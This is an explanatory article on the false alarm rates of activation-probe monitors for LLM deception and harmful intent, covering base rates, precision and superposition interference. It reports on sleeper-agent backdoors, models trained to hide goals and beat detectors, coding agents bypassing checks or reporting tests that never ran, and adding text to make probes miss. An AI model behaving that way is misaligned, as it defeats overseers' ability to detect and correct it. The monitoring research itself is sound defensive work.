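# False alarm rates of activation-based monitors for deception and harmful intent

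## How an activation monitor works and how its errors are counted

An activation-based monitor is a safety tool for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. While a model processes text, the monitor reduces the model's internal numbers, called activations, to a single score and raises an alarm when that score passes a threshold. AI companies use these monitors to detect requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the monitors that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models. Researchers also test whether the technique can detect a model that lies, or one that behaves well until a trigger makes it misbehave.

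These monitors sometimes flag innocent activity and sometimes miss harmful activity. Changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Because almost all traffic is innocent, a monitor with a very low false alarm rate in testing can still produce many more false alarms than real ones in use.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B has 80. An activation depends on its own token and all the tokens before it, so the activation at the last word of a request can carry information about the whole request.

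A feature is a property of the text, such as its language, its topic or its truth. Most monitors rely on the assumption that a model encodes many features as directions in the space of activations. The sum w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … measures how far an activation x lies along a direction w. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) examined this assumption for truth by plotting the activations of LLaMA-2 models on simple statements, for example that a certain city is in a certain country. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, comparisons of numbers clustered by surface traits instead, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

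### From labelled texts to an alarm

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built several linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, including one for deception.

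An activation monitor is trained on labelled texts. Bajwa and Poesio wrote two versions of a conversation for each of 306 true facts. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation, describes the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other. In both, a user asks for a fact and the assistant begins to state it, but the text stops five words before the end, so the sentence could still finish truthfully or falsely. The versions differ only in the instruction, so the monitor can't learn to tell them apart by the topic or wording of the rest of the text. Training sets vary enormously in size. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information on biological weapons, whereas a probe that Anthropic published in 2024 needed two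 short texts.

Next, the builder runs the model on every text and stores the activations. The builder also has to decide which tokens and which layer to use. Bajwa and Poesio kept only the tokens of the assistant's answer, because the system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive" and would reveal the label. They tried all 32 layers by cross-validation, which means fitting on one part of the training data and testing on the rest. The best layer was 12 for deception and 19 for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. Kramár and colleagues simply use a layer from the middle of the model.

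Then come the weights. Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability, p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and b is a constant. With label y = 1 for harmful and 0 for innocent, a training program adjusts w and b to make the total of −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p) over all examples as small as possible, so that confident mistakes cost the most. The alternative needs no optimisation at all. One averages the harmful activations, averages the innocent ones and subtracts:

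w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark named this the mass-mean probe. It depends only on the means of the two classes. Logistic regression uses every training example, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can therefore separate the classes better when their means are not the best guide. But it may also tilt the direction away from the feature itself to reduce interference from another feature that varies in the training texts.

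Neither logistic regression nor the difference of means is better in every case. Bajwa and Poesio compared them on texts unlike the training data, using AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. For deception, the best logistic regression probe reached 0.722 and the best difference of means 0.696, but for sycophancy a difference of means scored highest, at 0.879. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probed nine models for whether their answers were correct, found that the difference of means worked better with a few dozen labelled examples, because a mean is easier to estimate than a separating plane. More elaborate classifiers add little on texts like the training data. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, and a small neural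 network with 1.4 million parameters scored 88.2. The kind of text being tested matters far more than the choice of classifier. Three of the five deception probes that Bajwa and Poesio trained perfectly ranked held-out examples similar to their training data, but none exceeded an AUROC of 0.706 on role-played lies.

An activation monitor scores each token in a text and must combine those scores into one. The simplest method is to average them. Others use the last token's score, the maximum score or a learned weighting, and the choice matters most for long texts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens, so that a single token with an unusually high score cannot cause a whole conversation to be flagged.

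Last, the builder sets a threshold τ, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds it. The right τ depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so training does not supply it. Kramár and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the τ that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, in which a false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss rate. Given enough innocent examples, statistical methods can also certify that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate within a stated limit.

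### Cheap access to what the output may hide

The main advantage of activation monitors is that they need little extra compute. The model already computes its activations to answer, so the monitor adds only a weighted sum, whereas a separate language model has to process the whole conversation again. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running it, and they use 0.1% as an illustrative figure for a probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that probes use about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors with similar performance. Complete systems save less because they usually pass suspicious cases to a classifier that needs more compute. Anthropic reports about 1% extra compute for its current safeguard, down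 from 23.7% for the previous one. A probe is also fast enough to flag a malicious request before an agent, a model that acts through software tools, takes its first step, according to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026).

The second advantage is that activations may differ where outputs do not. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can test detectors on them. Both deny having a particular hidden goal, but one of them does have it, so only its denial is a lie. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a reader could not tell which denial is false. A nonlinear probe (a small neural network) on the activations caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

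*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states a limit on this advantage as a proposition. For a fixed model, the input text completely determines the activations, so an ideal reader of the full text could in principle recover any information they contain. A probe therefore helps only because real readers have finite ability and budget. The limit does not apply to the two denials, because they come from two different models and the transcript does not show which model wrote it.

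### Counting the errors

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, those in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones; the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe's rates, applied to 1,000 conversations of each kind, give these counts, with low-stakes conversations in the place of innocent cases:

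| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should raise an alarm | 430 hits | 570 misses | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 10 false alarms | 990 correct passes | 1,000 |

The detection rate (also called the true positive rate or recall) is the share of cases in the first row that the monitor flags, 430/1,000 or 43%. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the flagged share of the second row, 10/1,000 or 1%. Together, the two rates are the monitor's operating point at that threshold. Precision is the share of all alarms, shown in the first column, that are real, 430/440 or 98%. Unlike the two rates, precision depends on the mix of cases. With 100,000 innocent conversations instead of 1,000, the monitor would raise 1,000 false alarms at the same threshold, and precision would drop to 430/1,430, or 30%.

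Most papers summarise a probe by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random innocent one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. It does not change with the proportion of harmful cases, which makes it convenient for comparing models, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) observes. For the same reason, it does not show the collapse of precision just described. The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on the proportion of harmful cases, and for random guessing it equals that proportion.

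AUROC also doesn't determine what share of harmful cases a monitor catches at a given false alarm rate. Suppose one monitor scores 90% of harmful cases above every innocent case and the other 10% below every innocent case. Its AUROC is 0.90, and it can catch 90% of harmful cases with no false alarms. Suppose a second monitor scores 10% of innocent cases above every harmful case and the rest below every harmful case. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but it catches no harmful cases at any false alarm rate below 10%.

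To get from AUROC to a detection rate one has to assume something about the shape of the scores. The usual assumption is two normal distributions, the bell curves of elementary statistics, with equal spread. Measure scores in standard deviations from the innocent mean, and let the harmful mean lie d above it. The difference between a random harmful score and a random innocent one is then normal with mean d and standard deviation √2, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. Solving for d and placing the threshold z standard deviations above the innocent mean gives

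detection rate = Φ(√2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − z), with false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(z).

For an AUROC of 0.95, the formula gives a detection rate of 85% at a false alarm rate of 10% (z = 1.28), 50% at 1% (z = 2.33) and 22% at 0.1% (z = 3.09). For an AUROC of 0.99, the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 0.1% is 58%.

Real scores may not follow the bell curve, especially in the tails, where strict thresholds lie. Gao tested an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.945 on the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues. It caught 50% at a false alarm rate of 1.0%, close to the 47% that the formula gives. The formula was much less accurate for another monitor Gao tested, which predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, so the formula predicts 64% detection at a false alarm rate of 5%, but the monitor caught none of 38 harmful cases at the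 threshold Gao had fixed for that rate. Some of this gap may arise because the AUROC referred to single attempts and the alarms to groups of ten, but a reader could not have foreseen the failure from the AUROC alone.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory run on a probe that predicts refusals, Gao changed the training objective to favour low false alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms dropped from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt at a stricter threshold failed, so the change does not reliably help, but the result is a reason not to choose between monitors on AUROC alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues prefer a version of AUROC that spaces false alarm rates logarithmically between 0.1% and 10%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same measure, on the grounds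 that detection at a single false alarm rate is often too noisy.

### Three different targets

A harmful request by a user, a deceptive statement by the model and a hidden plan in the model are separate targets for an activation monitor, and each has its own innocent cases. Papers on these monitors often treat "harmful intent" or "deception" as if these were one target.

Whether a request is harmful depends on what the user writes, not on whether the model is honest. Kramár and colleagues' monitors are meant to detect requests to carry out cyberattacks, and cybersecurity experts can label examples by reading them. The typical false alarm is a legitimate question that resembles a harmful request, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked.

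Deceptive statements are harder to label because they involve the model's own beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues narrow the target to knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for the belief: the conversation establishes the fact, the model states the fact once some pressure to lie is gone, or the model's training could not have succeeded unless it knew the fact. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use the stricter definition of strategic deception, a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Neither definition includes honest mistakes or invented facts. Role-play is disputed because a model that follows an instruction to act as a liar may not intend to mislead anyone.

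A hidden plan can exist before the model has said anything false. Anthropic's 2024 probe monitored "sleeper agents", models that write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024. The probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, and predicted whether the model would misbehave. An innocent case is an ordinary coding question without the trigger. Smith and colleagues doubt that such a model deceives strategically, since it may only be carrying out a conditioned reflex.

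The last two targets overlap when a model lies about an aim it acquired in training, and a detector that catches simpler lies may not catch these. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities. On models that were only prompted to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of innocent cases passed) was between 0.81 and 0.85. On 13 models trained to conceal a belief or a behaviour, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since reported that probes trained on a much larger and more varied collection of falsehoods work well in the same setting.

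## Working out the false alarm rate one can afford

The share of a monitor's alarms that are real depends on its detection rate, its false alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of all monitored cases that are harmful. If one first decides what share of alarms must be real for them to be worth acting on, the same calculation gives the highest acceptable false alarm rate.

### From base rate to precision

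Write π for the base rate, t for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate. Among N cases, Nπ are harmful, and the monitor flags Nπt of them. The other N(1 − π) are innocent, and it flags N(1 − π)f of those. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms cancels N and gives Bayes' rule:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has a detection rate of 0.9. The monitor catches 90 harmful exchanges. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 90/10,089, or 0.9%. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises precision to 8%, and lowering it to 0.01% raises precision to 47%. If 10,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, precision would be 48% at a false alarm rate of 1%. The table gives the precision for these two base rates and for a test set that is half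 harmful, all with t = 0.9.

| False alarm rate | Base rate 0.01% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 48% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 47% | 99% | 99.99% |

The rule is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance that a case is harmful divided by the chance that it is innocent:

precision/(1 − precision) = π/(1 − π) × t/f

The first factor on the right is the odds before the alarm, 1 to 9,999 in the example. The second, t/f, is the likelihood ratio. When t = 0.9 and f = 1%, it equals 90, so an alarm raises the odds to 90 to 9,999. The alarm is still probably false, but the exchange is far more suspicious than a random one.

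Lowering f usually helps precision more than raising t. The detection rate cannot exceed 1, so going from 0.9 to perfect detection improves the odds that an alarm is correct by only a ninth, while f can fall by factors of ten. A stricter threshold lowers t as well as f, but under the bell-curve assumption of the previous section, tightening f from 1% to 0.1% at an AUROC of 0.95 still raises the likelihood ratio from 50 to 220. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this raises precision from 0.5% to about 2%. With an AUROC of 0.99 and f = 0.1%, precision at the same base rate is about 5%.

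Recalibrating a monitor means rescaling its scores so that, for example, 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 are harmful. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a study of tools that predict violence by US defendants awaiting trial, proves that recalibration leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. If the rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, every old threshold has a new counterpart that flags the same cases. Recalibration can therefore make a monitor's stated probabilities more accurate, but improving precision at a given detection rate takes a monitor that better separates harmful cases from harmless ones.

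### Solving for the false alarm rate

To find the false alarm rate that a wanted precision P requires, rearrange the odds form:

f = t × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P

For half of the alarms to be real, the last factor is 1 and f must be roughly πt, so the monitor may flag about as many innocent exchanges as harmful ones. In the example with 100 harmful exchanges in a million, the false alarm rate must then be 0.009%. It would have to be 0.001% for a precision of 90%, but could be 0.08% for 10%.

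Pollanen tabulates the same requirement as a likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 1%, 50% precision requires a ratio of 99, and 90% precision requires 891. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe has a ratio of 43 at a 1% false alarm rate.

Sometimes the limit is the number of alarms that staff can read. If they can read R alarms out of N exchanges a day, the total N(πt + (1 − π)f) must not exceed R, so

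f ≤ (R/N − πt)/(1 − π)

If a monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges in a million exchanges a day, and the team can read 500 alarms a day, the false alarm rate f can be at most 0.041%. At that rate, 18% of the alarms are real. If traffic grows to five million exchanges a day with the same base rate, the monitor raises 450 real alarms, which leaves room for only 50 false ones. The false alarm rate must then fall to 0.001%, about 40 times lower. At ten million exchanges a day, the monitor would overload the team even with no false alarms, because it would raise 900 real ones.

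In all these formulas, f is the false alarm rate of the whole system. A company that runs 20 probes for different harms, each with a false alarm rate of 0.05%, may flag up to 1% of innocent exchanges. Repeated checks during one long task add up in a similar way. Even a rule that requires many matches can flag a lot of innocent people. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives the example of a surveillance system with 1,000 indicators, each of which matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time. If the system flags anyone with 15 or more matches, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people.

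### The precedent in computer security

Intrusion detection systems, which search network logs for signs of a break-in, face the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day with traces in ten records each, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. At that base rate, a detector that catches every intrusion record needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of them at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real.

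A limit on the number of false alarms can look strict but leave precision very low. Axelsson grouped the million records into 100,000 events and considered a limit of 100 false alarms a day. That limit permits a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but with at most two real intrusions a day, only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson therefore recommended judging the number of false alarms against the expected number of intrusions rather than the number of innocent events. By that standard, several detectors in published tests had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, although the best came close to the requirement.

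Low precision may also lead reviewers to ignore alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but cited studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore alarms even when there were few enough to investigate them all. Although this extrapolates from other workplaces, it is a reason to aim for higher precision than reviewing capacity alone would require.

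When harm is rare, the absence of an alarm only slightly raises the probability that an exchange is innocent. In the example with a million exchanges and a false alarm rate of 1%, that probability rises from 99.99% for all exchanges to 99.999% for those the monitor passes.

### What the real base rates are

Axelsson had to guess the base rate. For language models there are now some counts from real use, though they measure different things.

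The most detailed come from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Another model graded the last reply in each conversation. Per 100,000 replies, the graders found:

- 259 in which the model claimed to have completed a task or answered a question when it had not;
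- 207 in which it misstated a tool's output or invented a result;
- 16 in which it complied with a request related to violent crime.

The first two counts do not require an intention to mislead, so they are probably too high for a monitor of strategic deception as Smith and colleagues define it. The third is probably too low for a monitor of harmful requests, because it leaves out requests that the model refused. The sample also excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's API and its coding agent, Codex.

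False alarms are a problem for measuring a low base rate as well as for monitoring. A grader that wrongly flagged one innocent reply in 10,000 would add ten false cases per 100,000, a large error in a count of 16. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that the measurements may be imperfect. Detecting deception also often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning.

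Base rates change from one model to the next. False statements about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. If 50% of a monitor's alarms were real on GPT-5.4, only 24% would be real on GPT-5.2 at the same detection and false alarm rates.

A developer can estimate the new model's base rate before release by taking old conversations, generating the next reply with the new model and grading the results. Williams and colleagues found that such forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, the safety report published with the model, implied about 47 harassment violations per 100,000 outputs; Williams and colleagues later measured 63. An error in the base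 rate causes a proportional error in the odds that an alarm is real, so a builder should repeat the calculation for the low end of the plausible range.

Coding agents have higher measured rates, partly because the unit is a whole session. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset and its own work. It found severe "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens or bypasses a check on its own work without permission, in 1.9% of the public sessions, and severe overselling, such as reporting tests that never ran, in 1.8%. A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and Transluce refined the criteria partly by having a second model argue against severe verdicts. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because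 that user's sessions had explicit review rules for the agent to break, so the 1.9% may be a poor guide to other users' sessions. Because it is a rate per session, it also cannot be used in the formula with a false alarm rate per reply, since π, t and f must all refer to the same unit.

Hidden plans appear to be much rarer. SecurityBrief reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. By a standard statistical rule, finding no cases in n trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. For ten million trajectories, this upper limit is 3 in ten million, assuming the monitor would have detected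 every scheming model. If the base rate were that high and the detection rate were 0.9, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 4 million for half of the alarms to be real. Verifying such a rate would take many millions of innocent trajectories.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps that it will go on to do something unethical. To estimate precision in real use, it assumes a far higher base rate, 8%, which is roughly the share of malicious queries in earlier studies of conversations between users and chatbots. The paper uses this figure as the closest proxy, and acknowledges in a footnote that malicious queries by users are not the same as misbehaviour by models. In its example, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% examines 100 queries. It flags about 7 of the 8 malicious queries and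 9 of the 92 benign ones, a precision of 44%. At the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for falsely claiming to have completed work, the same detector would have a precision of 2.3%.

The next table gives the false alarm rate at which half of the alarms would be real for each of these base rates, assuming a detection rate of 0.9.

| What counts as a case | Base rate | Affordable false alarm rate |
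|---|---|---|
| Malicious query by a user | 8% of queries | 7.8% |
| Severe monitor evasion by a coding agent | 1.9% of sessions | 1.7% |
| False claim to have completed work | 0.26% of replies | 0.23% |
| False statement about a tool | 0.21% of replies | 0.19% |
| Compliance with a request related to violent crime | 0.016% of replies | 0.014% |

The tolerable false alarm rate at the top is more than 500 times the one at the bottom. A builder who uses the 8% proxy for a monitor of rare misconduct would therefore set the threshold much too loosely.

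### Why scores on a balanced benchmark mislead

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark designed to study it. OpenAI's tests show how large this gap can be. On difficult prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues measured 0.014%, about 1,200 times lower.

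When half of the test cases are harmful, any reasonable monitor has a precision close to 100%, as the last column of the first table shows. On such a test, monitors with false alarm rates of 1% and 0.01% differ in precision by about one percentage point. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, their precision is 0.9% and 47%, respectively.

F1, which combines precision P and detection rate t as 2Pt/(P + t), also depends on the base rate. With t = 0.9 and f = 1%, F1 is 0.94 on a balanced test and 0.02 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A monitor that flags everything scores 0.667 on a balanced test, because it catches every harmful case and half of its alarms are real. GPT-4o scored 0.613 on PreAct-Bench, which is lower than flagging everything would have scored.

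The ranking of models can also change with the base rate. Google's Gemma3-27B had the highest F1 on PreAct-Bench, 0.839, apart from the model that generated the test data. But its precision, recalculated for a base rate of 8%, was 35%, the lowest of the seven models listed. GPT-5.4 had a lower F1, 0.815, but a precision of 100%. None of the seven met the paper's standard for a useful monitor, which was to miss at most 25% of the unethical trajectories with a precision of at least 70%.

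A monitor with 100% precision on a benchmark can still have low precision when unethical trajectories are rare. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, but the benchmark contains 1,000 trajectories, so at most 1,000 were innocent. By the 3/n rule, its true false alarm rate could still be 0.3%. It caught 69% of the unethical trajectories, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, those two rates would give a precision of about 2%.

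Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason and instead report the detection rate at a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below 10%. A reader can combine these two rates with any base rate. Their monitors read text instead of activations, but the same argument applies to activation monitors. A 10% limit is far too high for a busy service. In a million exchanges it allows about 100,000 false alarms, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real. A builder needs the detection rate at the much lower false alarm rate that the service can handle, with false alarms measured on innocent cases that resemble its real traffic.

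### What an alarm costs

The precision a monitor needs depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose that following up each alarm costs c and that catching a harmful case is worth B. Following up alarms is then worth the cost, on average, when precision exceeds c/B. If a review costs $2 and catching a harmful exchange is worth $1,000, precision must exceed 0.2%. The monitor in the first example, with a false alarm rate of 1%, has a precision of 0.9%, so its alarms are worth reviewing, provided there are enough reviewers for 10,089 alarms a day.

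Blocking an exchange has a different cost, because the harm falls on innocent users. If wrongly blocking someone costs L, blocking pays when the odds that an alarm is real exceed L/B. Substituting this into the odds form gives the largest acceptable false alarm rate:

f = t × π/(1 − π) × B/L

With 100 harmful exchanges in a million and t = 0.9, the false alarm rate can be at most 0.09% if a harm is ten times as bad as a wrongful block, and at most 0.9% if it is 100 times as bad. So a monitor for biological weapons can reasonably have a looser threshold than one for rude language, even at the same base rate. However, the limit is proportional to the ratio of L to B, and the estimates of both are often little better than guesses.

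Logging an alarm takes almost no resources and interrupts no one. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the log in the example would hold about 1% of the day's exchanges, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. An investigator searching the log would find one harmful exchange in every 112, compared with one in 10,000 in the full traffic.

The main reply to the argument from base rates is that an alarm that is usually false can still be useful if the next step takes few resources. Suppose a second automatic check also catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of innocent ones. Applied to the 10,089 alarms, it would pass on 81 real ones and about 100 false ones, a precision of 45%. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If both react to the same misleading feature, such as alarming vocabulary in a harmless question, far more false alarms will pass the second check.

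A next step that takes few resources, such as logging, may also come too late. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data, which nobody can retrieve once an agent has sent it out. A log helps with the investigation afterwards, but only blocking or pausing the agent would have prevented the loss. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where responding to every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Briefly pausing an AI agent while a second check runs can be a similar compromise, because a false alarm then delays the user's request instead of causing a refusal.

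## How interference between features causes false alarms and misses

A monitor for a rare harm may need a false alarm rate of 0.01% or less. Interference is one reason such rates are hard to reach. It is the part of a probe's score that comes from other features whose directions overlap with the probe's. Even if the probe's direction exactly matches the feature it should detect, interference can raise a harmless exchange's score above the threshold, causing a false alarm, or lower a harmful exchange's score below it, causing a miss.

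### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions can keep at most 4,096 features completely separate. A language model probably needs many more than that to predict text. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap somewhat. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and its evidence, including 2022 experiments in which Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass many features through a narrow layer.

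Interference causes little error when features are rarely active. In the smallest example in the survey, a single dimension stores two features, the first as +1 and the second as −1. If only one is active, the sign shows which. If both are active, they cancel, and the activation is 0, the same as when neither is active. When each feature is independently active in 1% of inputs, both are active in only one of every 10,000 inputs. But if the first feature is the harmful one, a monitor that flags activations above 0.5 misses 1% of harmful cases. Anyone who knew about the second feature could also cause a miss on purpose by adding text that activates it.

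In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are usually nearly at right angles. The overlap of two directions a and b, each of length 1, is their dot product a·b, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they coincide. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the overlap is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in size and can be positive or negative. A bound given by Shi and colleagues implies that a million features in this space must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0156 however they are arranged, which is practically the same as for random directions.

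It is unclear how much superposition real language models contain. Researchers have extracted 34 million candidate features from Claude 3 Sonnet, but they chose that number in advance, so it does not measure how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues found no reports of the number of recoverable features per dimension in any trained network.

### What goes into a probe's score

Suppose the activation x is a sum of features. Feature j has a direction aⱼ of length 1 and a strength sⱼ, which is 0 when the feature is inactive, and r is whatever the features do not account for:

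x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + r

Let feature 1 be the harmful one. A probe with weights w then gives the score

w·x = s₁(w·a₁) + [s₂(w·a₂) + s₃(w·a₃) + …] + w·r

The first term is the signal, the bracket is the cross-talk and the last term is the residual. Each active feature adds its strength times its overlap with the probe. Positive overlap raises the score, which can cause a false alarm on an innocent exchange, while negative overlap lowers it, which can cause a miss on a harmful one. The errors come from cross-talk that varies between exchanges, because the builder can offset a constant contribution by moving the threshold by the same amount.

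### A worked example

Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and 100 features are active at a time, all with strength 1 and random directions. If the probe points along the harmful feature, the signal is 1 when that feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Each other active feature's overlap with the probe has mean 0 and variance 1/4,096. The variances of 100 independent overlaps add up, so the cross-talk has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. For k active features in d dimensions, it is √(k/d). Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, prove that the bell curve describes such scores very well. For random directions, the scores of absent features follow it exactly at a given activation length, which hardly varies in 4,096 dimensions.

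With the threshold halfway, at 0.5, an innocent reading must be 3.2 standard deviations above its mean to cause an alarm, which happens for about 0.07% of innocent readings. By symmetry, about 0.07% of harmful readings fall below the threshold. The next table shows what happens when more features are active. In its last column, the threshold is raised until the false alarm rate is 0.01%.

| Active features | Standard deviation of cross-talk | False alarm rate at threshold 0.5 | Detection rate at a false alarm rate of 0.01% |
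|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 99.6% |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% | 79% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% | 30% |

With 400 active features, the probe still has an AUROC of 0.988 but misses 70% of harmful cases at the strict threshold. Longer and more complicated texts may activate more features, so the same probe could do well on short test prompts but badly on an agent's long trajectories.

Random overlaps cause fewer errors than a consistent overlap between the probe and a common feature. Suppose a common innocent feature, such as a medical topic, has a fixed overlap of 0.3 with the probe. With 100 other features active, innocent medical exchanges have a mean score of 0.3 instead of 0, and about 10% of them cross the threshold of 0.5, roughly 150 times as many as without the overlap. Harmful exchanges that contain a feature with an overlap of −0.3 have a mean score of 0.7, and the monitor misses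 about 10% of them. Averaging scores over many tokens reduces random cross-talk that changes from token to token, but not the effect of a topic that persists through the whole text.

### How wide a layer must be

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many dimensions a layer needs for linear probes to read all its features reliably. They assume m features, of which at most k are active at a time, with strengths between −1 and 1. Each feature's probe must be accurate to within a fixed error ε for every possible combination of active features.

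If no overlap between feature directions exceeds ε/k, then k active features can shift a monitor's score by at most ε in total. Random directions keep all overlaps among m features that small once the layer has about k² log m/ε² dimensions, up to a constant. The required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has dimensions. However, doubling the number of features active at once roughly quadruples the required width.

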